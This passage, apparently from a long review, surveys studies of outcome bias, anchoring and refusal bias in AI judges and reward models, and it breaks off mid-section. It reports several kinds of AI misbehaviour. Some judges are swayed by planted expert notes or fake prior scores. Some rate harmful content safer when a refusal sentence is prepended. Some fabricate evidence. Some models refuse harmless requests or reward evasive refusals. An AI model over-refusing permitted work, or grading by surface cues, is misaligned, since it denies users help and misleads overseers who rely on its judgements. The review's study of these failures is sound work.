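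A log that shows no harm after a refusal doesn't show whether the refusal was sound either. If the conversation would end at the refusal whether or not it was sound, the log would be the same in both cases, so by Bayes' rule a 0.80 probability that the refusal was sound stays at 0.80. Refusals are harder to judge by outcome than rejected loans. D'Amour can treat the result of a rejection as known, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. After a refusal, the user might search online, ask another model or mix the cleaners anyway, so the judge doesn't know what followed the refusal or what would have followed an answer.

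Developers can fill in some of the missing outcomes with data from more permissive models. *The Selective Labels Problem* similarly uses differences between human decision-makers, since a lenient one reveals results that a strict one would have hidden. D'Amour explains how a randomized trial of two existing systems can narrow the range for a third. A developer could likewise randomly assign borderline requests to a stricter or a more permissive model. But developers never learn of most injuries that follow a conversation, whereas lenders record repayments. It would also be reckless to answer the most dangerous requests just to observe the outcome.

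*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to get a single estimate instead of a range. Among cases that look alike in the records, the choice to accept or reject must be unrelated to how the case would have turned out. Every kind of case must also have some chance of acceptance. The first assumption can fail if the log omits a warning that the model received. The second fails for any kind of request that every model refuses, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, because without answered requests there is no way to estimate how many of those refusals prevented harm.

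## Do language models judge decisions by how they turned out?

Some language models judge decisions by how they turned out, and others hardly do. Models from 2023 blamed people for bad luck far more than human participants did. In a test from October 2026, the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models ignored chance failures completely, while several competing models did not. None of this evidence comes from models grading refusals, so any conclusion about refusals is an inference.

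### The flood story with models from 2023

Almeida and colleagues gave the story of Ms. Russel, the farmer who houses her workers by a river, to OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemini Pro. They copied the version in which readers estimate the probability of a flood before they learn how the story ends. They ran each model through the story 100 times. In each run, the model first gave its estimates, and the next prompt repeated them and added one of the two endings. The model then rated the probability of the flood, Ms. Russel's reasons for expecting no flood, her recklessness and negligence, and the blame and punishment she deserved.

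In this version, the ending's largest effect on people's ratings was d = 0.83, for punishment. The ending changed all six ratings from GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, but only the two probability ratings from Gemini Pro. The models' significant effects ranged from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97. Writing down an estimate in advance therefore did not stop the ending from changing the models' risk ratings.

The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. The models' ratings spread about half as widely as people's, so the same gap in points would give nearly twice the d. The d would be even larger for a model that gives almost the same rating every time.

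Almeida and colleagues also had to discard many responses, mostly because they contained the wrong number of ratings or none. Of 100 attempts per model, 99 were usable for GPT-4, 77 for Claude 2.1, 54 for Llama 2 and only 28 for Gemini Pro. Llama 2's first estimates already differed between the two groups (d = 0.60), before it had seen either ending. Discarding 46 responses may have left groups that were different from the start, in which case some of the later difference between them has nothing to do with the flood. The prompt also told the models to return numbers without explaining their reasoning, whereas a developer who uses a reasoning model as a judge would normally let it reason before giving a rating.

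A second experiment showed the models both endings side by side, without the preliminary estimates. This had made people's ratings of the two farmers much more alike, but the four models reacted in different ways:

- GPT-4 no longer rated the two farmers significantly differently on probability, reasons, recklessness or negligence. It gave the same flood probability, 50%, for both farmers in all 99 usable runs. It still assigned more blame and punishment when the flood came.
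- Gemini Pro showed no significant difference on any of these ratings, but only 27 of its responses were usable.
- Claude 2.1 gave both farmers about the same flood probability. The effects on reasons, recklessness and negligence fell from above 5 to below 2, which is still large. The effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37, and the effect on punishment from 2.86 to 5.62.
- Llama 2 showed larger effects than before on everything except Ms. Russel's reasons.

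Negligence ratings matter more than punishment ratings for grading AI responses because they are closer to measuring whether a decision was sound. GPT-4 gave the two farmers similar negligence ratings when it saw both, but different ratings when it saw only one. An AI judge in ordinary use sees only one outcome. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 rated the unlucky farmer as more negligent even when they saw both. Their ratings fit a rule that counts outcomes, which is the wrong rule for judging whether a decision was sound.

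In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models for 30 human cognitive biases, including hindsight bias. They ran 30,000 tests using management decisions, such as how to allocate a budget, and found each bias in at least some of the models.

### Predictions made after the fact

Recent models did much better on a test of hindsight bias from November 2026. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, An-Sheng Jhang used 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In the foresight version, the model estimated how likely one of the outcomes was. In the hindsight version, Jhang told the model that this outcome had happened, but asked it to set that aside and make a prediction from the situation alone.

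The measure is the hindsight estimate minus the foresight estimate, averaged over the two outcomes. Suppose a model puts the outcomes at 40% and 30% in foresight, and at 45% and 31% when told, in separate cases, that each one happened. The shifts are 5 points and 1 point, so the model scores 3. A model that can fully disregard the outcome should score about zero.

Jhang tested whether estimates shifted upward in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at a low and a high setting). They fell slightly in all four configurations. Gemini 3.8 Flash's estimates fell on average by at least 0.3 points at the low setting and at least 2.4 points at the high setting. Fischhoff's students, who had a similar instruction but different material, raised their estimates by 9.2 points. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not settle on a cause and mentions other possible ones, such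 as the wording of the hindsight question and the chance that the models had already seen these publicly available items.

The instruction to set the outcome aside made only a small difference. Removing it raised estimates by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting. Both increases are below the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. The answer format mattered at least as much. When the prompt asked Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one, its hindsight score rose by 4.53 points.

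The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that models have lost the bias since 2023. Jhang's situations involve no flood, no deaths and nobody to blame. Jhang asked for a prediction from the situation alone, whereas Almeida and colleagues asked the models to rate what had happened. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who gave language models clinical timelines and found shifts consistent with hindsight bias.

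Estimating a probability is also different from rating a decision. Like Baron and Hershey's participants, a model could accept the same odds before and after learning that a patient died, yet still rate the surgeon's decision lower because of the death. Jhang's results are evidence that hindsight bias is weak in these models for everyday events, but they don't show whether the same models have outcome bias.

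### Lessons drawn from good and bad luck

Among experiments on current models, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closest to Baron and Hershey's method. It holds the quality of a decision fixed, assigns the result, and checks whether the result changes the next decision. It tests AI agents that write notes about their past runs and read them before the next one. If an agent makes a good choice, gets a bad result by chance, and writes a note against the choice, that note can affect every later run.

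Nakayashiki created 256 recurring office tasks, such as exporting data or sending invoices. For each task, the agent chooses between two tools that cost the same but differ in reliability. In one sample prompt, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%. Nakayashiki built every task so that no single result could make the worse tool the better choice.

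The experiment had three steps:

1. A scripted run used either the better or the worse tool, and either succeeded or hit a temporary error.
2. A model read the script and wrote a lesson from it. It followed the instructions of ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents, which has one set of instructions for successful runs and another for failed ones.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one note. It then named the tool it would use first.

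The note contained either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the same choice with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task. Another condition used only an order to pick the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed and published the plan before collecting 90,084 answers from 11 models.

When the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure switched to the worse tool in 11.6% of runs. The rate was 0.4% when they instead read either an irrelevant note or the lesson from a success. When the better tool succeeded, the rate was 0.1% with either the lesson or the irrelevant note. Lucky and unlucky runs might have differed somewhat even without a lesson, so the main measure subtracts the difference seen with the irrelevant note. The effect is therefore (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points.

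Knowing about the failure hardly affected the models by itself, since those with the irrelevant note knew about it too. The same failure lesson also had little effect when the previous run had succeeded, leading to the worse tool in only 0.2% of runs. The combination of a failure and a written explanation of it led models to choose the worse tool. This may matter for AI judges, because many of them write a critique before they give a score, but Nakayashiki did not test judges.

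Some of the switches were defensible. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of tasks where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half. Only the 4.2 points clearly reflect mistakes, because without that statement a recent failure might mean that the tool is broken today, and trying the other one is reasonable. Similarly, a judge who lacks part of the record can reasonably treat a bad result as evidence.

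Lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and in 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The decision analyst in Amstat News regards dumb luck as the most damaging case for people, but these models did not learn the wrong thing from it, possibly because the record still showed the worse tool's poor results. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may matter too. After a failed run, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something was wrong with the choice. The scripts also differed, giving reliability as the reason for choosing the better tool but no reason for choosing the worse one.

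The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after a chance failure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The table shows results for the other six models and the results of two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Each figure is the share of runs in which the model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

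| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with a reminder about decision quality | Lesson, same instructions for success and failure | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
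| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The reminder about decision quality is close to the decision analyst's standard. It tells the model to judge whether the choice was sound given what was known before the result, and to recommend something else only if it was not. The other change uses the same instructions after successes and failures, and lets the model say that nothing needs to change. It lowered the average more, but it alters two things at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. Neither change worked for Mistral Large 4. Nakayashiki also tested them only with failures that carried no information about the choice, so a model that ignored every failure, including those of a tool that really had broken, would have done just as well.

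In one lesson, Claude Opus 5.5 described a failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)". Nakayashiki prints three lessons that misled the models that read them. All three recommend switching to the other tool if an error occurs during a run, but the models applied this advice to their first choice in the next run, before any error had occurred. Each model read only its own lessons, so the most resistant models may have written better lessons, read them more critically, or both.

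Kimi K3 never obeyed an unexplained order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in 4 of 1,024 answers. But both switched to it in more than 10% of runs after reading a lesson drawn from a chance failure.

### Judges that see someone else's verdict first

Several experiments from 2026 measure anchoring in AI judges. Psychologists call it anchoring when another verdict given along with the response, such as a score from an earlier round or a reviewer's note, pulls the judge's own rating towards it. This resembles outcome bias because something outside the response changes the rating. But the experiments are only indirect evidence about outcome bias, because a verdict is an opinion about quality rather than an event. A judge might be swayed by hearing that a colleague thought an operation unwise but not by hearing that the patient died, or the reverse.

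The mildest cue in these experiments is a label identifying who wrote a text, which leaves the judge to infer which text is better. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare pairs of summaries. Most pairs were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little reason to prefer either summary. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older, extractive program. They compared the models' verdicts under true labels, flipped labels, and placebo badges that looked credible but carried no information.

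With true labels, all the movement in the judges' verdicts was towards the summary that the label favoured. The same was true of three of the five judges with placebo badges. Flipped labels barely moved verdicts in the direction they suggested. But when the researchers showed flipped labels first and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. These results are hard to reconcile, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. The share of movement that follows a label also doesn't show how much the verdicts moved overall.

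They also tested a protocol called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, supported by quotations, without giving a verdict. The protocol then locks the notes, and the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone. The scores determine the ranking. Under this protocol, judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts when the true labels appeared. When the four criteria were listed but no notes were locked, judges still changed 76% to 82%. Locking the notes may be the important part. In the flood experiment, the models wrote down their estimates before the ending but were free to give new ones afterwards.

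A previous score is a more explicit cue. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its previous score. The researchers had picked this score at random from below the pass mark, but the judges had no way of knowing that.

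Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings when they saw the prior score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. The prompts with a score also mentioned the number of earlier attempts, so the score may not account for the whole drop. On one creative-writing text, the first digit of GPT-4.1's rating was a 5 with 93% probability when the prompt gave no prior score, and almost certainly a 4 when it gave one, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues never used prior scores above the pass mark, so the study doesn't show whether an undeserved high score would raise ratings.

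The same team then used 441 real messages that people had labelled for compliance with a messaging policy. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages afresh, but only 11.3% when it could see the classifier's wrong label. For the other 219 messages, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. A warning to disregard earlier verdicts prevented this loss. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, the same warning didn't reduce the effect, and instructions to reason step by step increased it.

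Verdicts on other cases can similarly influence a model's decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models borderline requests for refunds, repairs and similar claims, along with the written policy and three similar past cases. In one example, an Airbnb guest complains that the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rejected this request all six times when the past cases were labeled "deny", and approved it all six times when the same cases were labeled "approve". Across all requests, switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised its approval rate by 39.1 percentage points.

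Yao and colleagues found no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus and Sol also resisted misleading lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment, so the two results somewhat support each other. But a model that passes one of these tests may still fail another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also resisted the lessons, but past verdicts swayed it by 11 points with one set of cases and 23 points with another.

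A false verdict can still mislead judges that have tools to check the facts. *Grounded but Not Immune* examined four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to find out whether an agent had completed its task. The researchers recorded each judge's own verdict, then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database, and the judge failed it even after confirming that all 200 had arrived.

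When the two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, abandoned a correct verdict, they had usually investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the note. This happened in 67% to 75% of such cases, though the percentages are approximate because they rest on a panel of three other AI judgments. The two open-weight judges more often made up evidence or stopped looking too early. Notes that claimed failure usually harmed verdicts more than notes that claimed success, and the opposite happened on only one of the five sets of tasks. Nakayashiki's models likewise reacted to bad luck but not to good luck, although the instructions there may have caused the difference.

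With one added line instructing Sonnet 4.6 to reach its own conclusion and not defer to earlier reviews, the note overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the note also led the judge to correct fewer of its mistakes, 12% instead of 30%. Unlike the patient's death in Baron and Hershey's cases, an expert's review can be worth considering, so deferring to it is an error only when the judge has better evidence of its own.

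These experiments varied only the reviewer's opinion, but real incident reports often combine opinions with outcomes. A log might record that a user was injured and that a reviewer later called the answer unsafe. If a judge then gives the answer a lower score, the injury, the opinion or both may be responsible.

### Refusals with different outcomes

No published study appears to have given AI judges the same refusal with different, randomly assigned outcomes. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines a closely related question, whether AI judges and other tools for detecting bias flag refusals as harmful, but it doesn't vary what happened after the refusals.

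Suppose a model refuses to say which household chemicals are dangerous together, and the log shows that the user then mixed two cleaners and fell ill. Nakayashiki's results suggest that a judge asked to explain what went wrong might be more likely to mark down the refusal than one that is only told about the illness. They also suggest that the verdict would depend heavily on which model is the judge. Both predictions could be wrong, because the models in that experiment chose between tools for their own next run and did not grade anyone else's decision.

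Outcome bias may also be larger with refusals. Nakayashiki's models saw both tools' success rates, yet the effect was still about four times as large when the record didn't include whether failures were independent as when it did. A judge of refusals usually can't look up how often people who ask this question come to harm after a refusal or after an answer, so it has less to weigh against the one result it can see.

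## Do AI judges favour refusals?

AI judges usually mark refusals down, but they are more lenient than users when a refusal cites ethics. The best evidence concerns two judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Newer judges recognise refusals reliably, but researchers have rarely tested how much credit these judges give refusals. Studies so far have not told judges what happened after a response, so the results are only indirect evidence of outcome bias.

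### Human raters rewarded evasive answers

Human raters were teaching models to refuse too much before AI judges became common. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often declined to discuss controversial questions. Once a user had sent an objectionable message, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attribute this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Anthropic had asked the workers which response was more harmless, and a reply such as "I can't answer that" is harmless.

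In new comparison tests, the researchers told crowdworkers that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to one that dodged the question. In training, the researchers replaced the human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model, which compared two responses using one of 16 written principles. Crowdworkers still labelled helpfulness. The new assistant was almost never evasive, but with too much training it became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

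Under the new instructions, a model trained on the earlier human labels also lost harmlessness points late in its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive because its reward model gave evasive answers higher scores, while raters now had instructions to penalise evasion. The same refusal can therefore win or lose depending on what raters are asked. This matters for AI judges too, because some studies ask them which response is better and others ask which is safer.

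### Ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena

The most direct comparison of AI judges with users uses data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 of these response pairs, all from single-prompt conversations.

Pasch identified refusals with a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled responses. It sorts responses into ordinary answers, refusals, and disclaimers, which state a concern or limitation but still answer at least in part. It also labels refusals and disclaimers as ethical or technical. Its labels were correct about 88% of the time. It found 2,655 ethical refusals and 3,202 technical ones.

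| Response | Evaluator | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Users | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| | GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 9% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| Technical refusal | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% |

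Ethical refusals won almost four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but they still lost far more often than they won. Their loss rate was nearly the same with GPT-4o (50%) as with users (51%). With GPT-4o, their win rate was 23 percentage points higher and their tie rate 22 points lower.

GPT-4o declares fewer ties in general, but this alone cannot explain the gap. The reduction in ties was split about evenly between wins and losses for ordinary answers (10 points to wins, 11 to losses) and technical refusals (11 to wins, 13 to losses). Only for ethical refusals did nearly all of it go to wins. These totals don't show how the verdict on any particular pair changed. But pairs of two ethical refusals can't account for the extra wins, because breaking such a tie adds one win and one loss. The extra wins must come from ethical refusals compared with other kinds of response.

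Llama 3 70B shows a weaker version of the pattern. It gave fewer ties, which raised wins by 19 points and losses by 7 for ethical refusals. For technical refusals, wins rose by 8 points and losses by 20.

Pasch also ran a regression that accounted for the length of each response, its similarity to the prompt, and whether the competing response was a refusal or a disclaimer. Compared with an ordinary answer, an ethical refusal was 32 percentage points less likely to win with users, 12 points less likely with GPT-4o and 23 points less likely with Llama 3 70B. For technical refusals, the penalties were 20, 20 and 29 points. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, and both judges did the opposite. Pasch calls the judges' leniency towards ethical refusals a moderation bias and found nothing similar for disclaimers.

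Pasch does not establish which refusals were warranted and deliberately takes no position on whether the users or the judges were right. Suppose a user asks for instructions to make a toxic gas, and one model refuses while the other provides them. A judge that picks the refusal is right, even if the user votes for the instructions. If the user instead asks which cleaning products to keep apart, a judge that picks the refusal is wrong, but both cases add equally to the gap in Pasch's table. Arena users also have a stake in the result, because they vote on responses to their own requests.

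### A refusal sentence in front of an unchanged answer

An experiment that changes only the wording of responses doesn't have to settle which refusals were warranted. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families on 4,606 responses to prompts about topics such as self-harm, misinformation and child sexual abuse. They added the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of each response and changed nothing else. They call the addition an apology, but it is also a refusal, which the rest of the response contradicts. In one example, the sentence comes before a list of tweets claiming that aircraft spray the public with unknown chemicals.

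In the first test, each judge compared a response with its altered copy and said which was safer. The correct answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost, so an unbiased judge should score about 0. In the second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two models, and the researchers added the sentence to all the responses from one of them. The score is the change in that model's win rate.

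| Judge | Altered copy against original | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The first column makes the preference look stronger than it is. The two texts differ only in the added sentence, so a judge that is reluctant to declare a tie has no other basis for choosing between them. GPT-4 Turbo's score of +97 means that it almost always chose the altered copy, but it may have judged that copy only slightly safer. When the responses differed in other ways too, the effect shrank to 15 points. That is still large for a comparison between models and well above the noise, since repeating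 the same comparisons changed win rates by at most 0.6 points.

Agreement with humans did not reveal the problem. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with trained annotators more often than Command R Plus did (67% of pairs against 62%), even though the added sentence hardly affected Command R Plus. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that merely looks for apologies will often agree with people who read the content.

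They also combined judges into juries that decide by majority vote. The best jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen for their robustness, agreement with humans, and biases that might cancel out. It was much less sensitive to the added sentence than most individual judges, but the sentence still influenced it. Two of its three members favoured the sentence when they judged alone, and a majority vote cannot remove a bias that most of the jury shares.

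These results show that many judges from 2023 and 2024 treated refusal wording as a sign of safety. They don't show that the judges overrated real refusals, because the altered responses went on to answer the request. Trusting the wording made the judges too lenient towards harmful content, whereas overrating real refusals would make them too strict with helpful answers.

### Tests of newer judges

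Apologies are becoming a less useful sign of a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classified how 16 language models responded to 200 harmful requests. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 apologised in at most 4%. A judge that relies on "I'm sorry" to identify refusals would miss most of those from these newer models.

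Refusals still contain other cues, however. About 90% of refusals in the study said openly that the model would not do what the user asked, 70% justified this on ethical grounds, and 23% gave no reason. If current judges share the leniency that Pasch found towards ethical refusals, it would apply to most refusals of harmful requests. No published study appears to have repeated Pasch's comparison using the leading models of late 2026.

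*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that added refusal wording barely changes the verdicts of most newer safety judges but still sways a few, and that instructions to grade only the content help. Other changes of style can also affect verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses as stories, and the share of harmful responses that three specialised safety judges missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. The new style had almost no effect on human judgments.

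Newer judges are good at recognising a refusal, which is easier than deciding how good it is. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) had three judges check translations and summaries of criminal-court material. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals, with a kappa of about 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The judges found refusals in 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. But they agreed so little on quality that the researchers dropped that measure.

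*PsychoSafe* (2026), a paper on psychology-informed refusals, similarly found that AI judges and humans largely agreed on whether a response refused. But the judge rated the psychological quality of responses higher than either of two human annotators did, by 0.56 and 0.94 points on average. The annotators barely agreed with each other on that criterion (kappa 0.20), so their ratings are a weak standard to check the judge against and don't prove that it was too generous.

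A judge that recognises refusals correctly can still be too lenient about harm. In *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models handle requests that would shift power, the judge agreed with human annotators about refusals roughly as well as they agreed with each other. But it flagged none of the 6 responses, out of 60, that a majority of annotators considered harmful. Six is a small sample, and the annotators often disagreed about harm, but the result is a reason not to assume that AI judges are always more cautious than people.

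### Needless refusals and poor refusals

A judge that checks only for safety cannot detect over-refusal. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) labels responses to risky questions in Chinese as safe, unsafe or disputed, and counts a clean refusal as safe. This rule is sensible for finding harmful content, but a model that refused every question would get a perfect score, so developers need a separate measure of whether refusals are necessary. Even on safety alone, none of the seven judges tested in the paper was best at both catching unsafe responses and avoiding false alarms.

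*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill (stop) a Python process. A model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse this harmless request. Developers can count such refusals by using prompts they already know to be harmless. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to detect refusals of harmless prompts during training and lowers the model's reward for them. The judge only has to detect a refusal, not decide whether it was warranted, because the prompts are already known to be harmless.

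Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, try to separate justified from unjustified refusals within the same dataset. A language model records features of each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants a method or steps, and whether the response refuses. Eight fixed rules then assign one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

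These rules treat a refusal as justified when the user asks for step-by-step instructions for making a toxic gas, and as unjustified when a teacher asks, for a lesson, which household chemicals are dangerous together. If someone asks the teacher's question without giving a reason, and the language model labels it as a chemistry question that requests no method, no rule covers either a refusal or a full answer. The system therefore ranks neither above the other, although this is the kind of case where a developer most needs a verdict.

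Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on 465 pairs of responses that they had labelled in this way. The training reduced over-refusal, measured on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, from 45.2% to 40.8%. The refusal rate on 655 toxic prompts fell only slightly, from 86.1% to 85.0%.

Even a necessary refusal can be a poor response. For example, a flat "no" to someone who mentions suicide may discourage them from seeking help. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 small and medium-sized models 2,612 open-ended questions based on Australian guidelines for psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response refused and, separately, whether it was ethical. To count as ethical, a response had to meet a basic standard of quality and avoid eight kinds of violation, such as breaching confidentiality or claiming false credentials.

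A model's refusal rate was a poor predictor of how ethical its responses were. Med42-Llama-8B refused 32% of the questions, and 37% of its responses were ethical. Baichuan-m1-14B refused 9%, and 78% of its responses were ethical. But SQPsychLLM-8B refused 1%, and only 10% of its responses were ethical, partly because more than half failed the quality check.

Shen and colleagues also searched the responses for typical refusal phrases and report much higher refusal rates, between 58% and 97%. These rates may be inverted, because subtracting each one from 100% gives a result within 15 percentage points of GPT-5-mini's rate for every model. The reported rates are therefore weak evidence that the two methods disagree, but the comparison between GPT-5-mini's refusal counts and its ethics ratings doesn't depend on them.

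Users care about the form of a refusal too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate the responses they received. Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they played. Among the responses that withheld something, they preferred partial compliance, which means giving general information without usable details and without mentioning that anything is withheld. Partial compliance lowered their ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

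Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. The researchers see this as a conflict with what users want. But they define partial compliance as deliberately vague or incomplete, and a user might not notice that anything is missing. An open refusal tells people they need to look elsewhere, so a judge could have a good reason to prefer it. A response can also be open about refusing and still be useful. Li and colleagues found that 39% of refusals included some actual help with a safer alternative, which is what OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages.

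### Why judges may be more lenient than users

Pasch suggests that judges have learned safety norms. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way may rate the same behaviour favourably in another model. This would explain why GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B were lenient towards ethical refusals but not technical ones. Pasch could not test the idea because he had no access to the judges' training. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 7.1 million prompts and responses, used judges from two model families to reduce the risk that shared safety training would make its results circular.

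Judges may instead react to particular words. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed that a single sentence can sway a judge even when the response later contradicts it. Apologies can't fully explain Pasch's result, because technical refusals often begin with one too, but words such as "harmful" or "inappropriate" might. Models that over-refuse also seem to react to particular words. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", which a model refused until the researchers replaced the alarming words with neutral ones. A judge that relied on the same words could approve the needless refusal, although the study did not test judges.

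A third possibility is that the judges correctly apply a reasonable policy that users dislike. *Let Them Down Easy!* offers some support for this, since its participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. For questions that looked harmless, most of the reward models favoured full or partial answers when the user's motive was harmless, and flat or explained refusals when it was malicious. A preference for the wording of refusals would not explain this switch. But the reward models were less consistent on questions that looked harmful, where two of them ranked full answers first whatever the motive.

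Needless refusals could help distinguish these explanations. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, a judge that applies a reasonable policy should mark the refusal down about as much as users do. A judge that reacts to alarming words or follows a general norm of caution would still be lenient. Pasch's data cannot distinguish these explanations because the study did not separate necessary ethical refusals from needless ones.

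A judge could also be lenient because it imagines an injury that the refusal prevented. That would be closer to outcome bias, but it would produce the same pattern of wins and losses in Pasch's data.

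## Do AI judges favour confident answers over hedged ones?

AI judges usually prefer a plain answer to the same answer with a hedge. Strong judges rarely choose a wrong answer because it sounds surer, but reward models often do. Researchers have found a preference for hedged answers in image descriptions, and one AI judge rated confident medical advice much too harshly. Most of this evidence shows surface-form bias, because the researchers changed an answer's wording but not its correctness.

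### How an unbiased judge would rank four answers

Suppose a user asks which household product is dangerous to mix with bleach. Ammonia is a correct answer and baking soda is a wrong one, and a model can give either with or without a hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how an unbiased reward model should rank the four responses:

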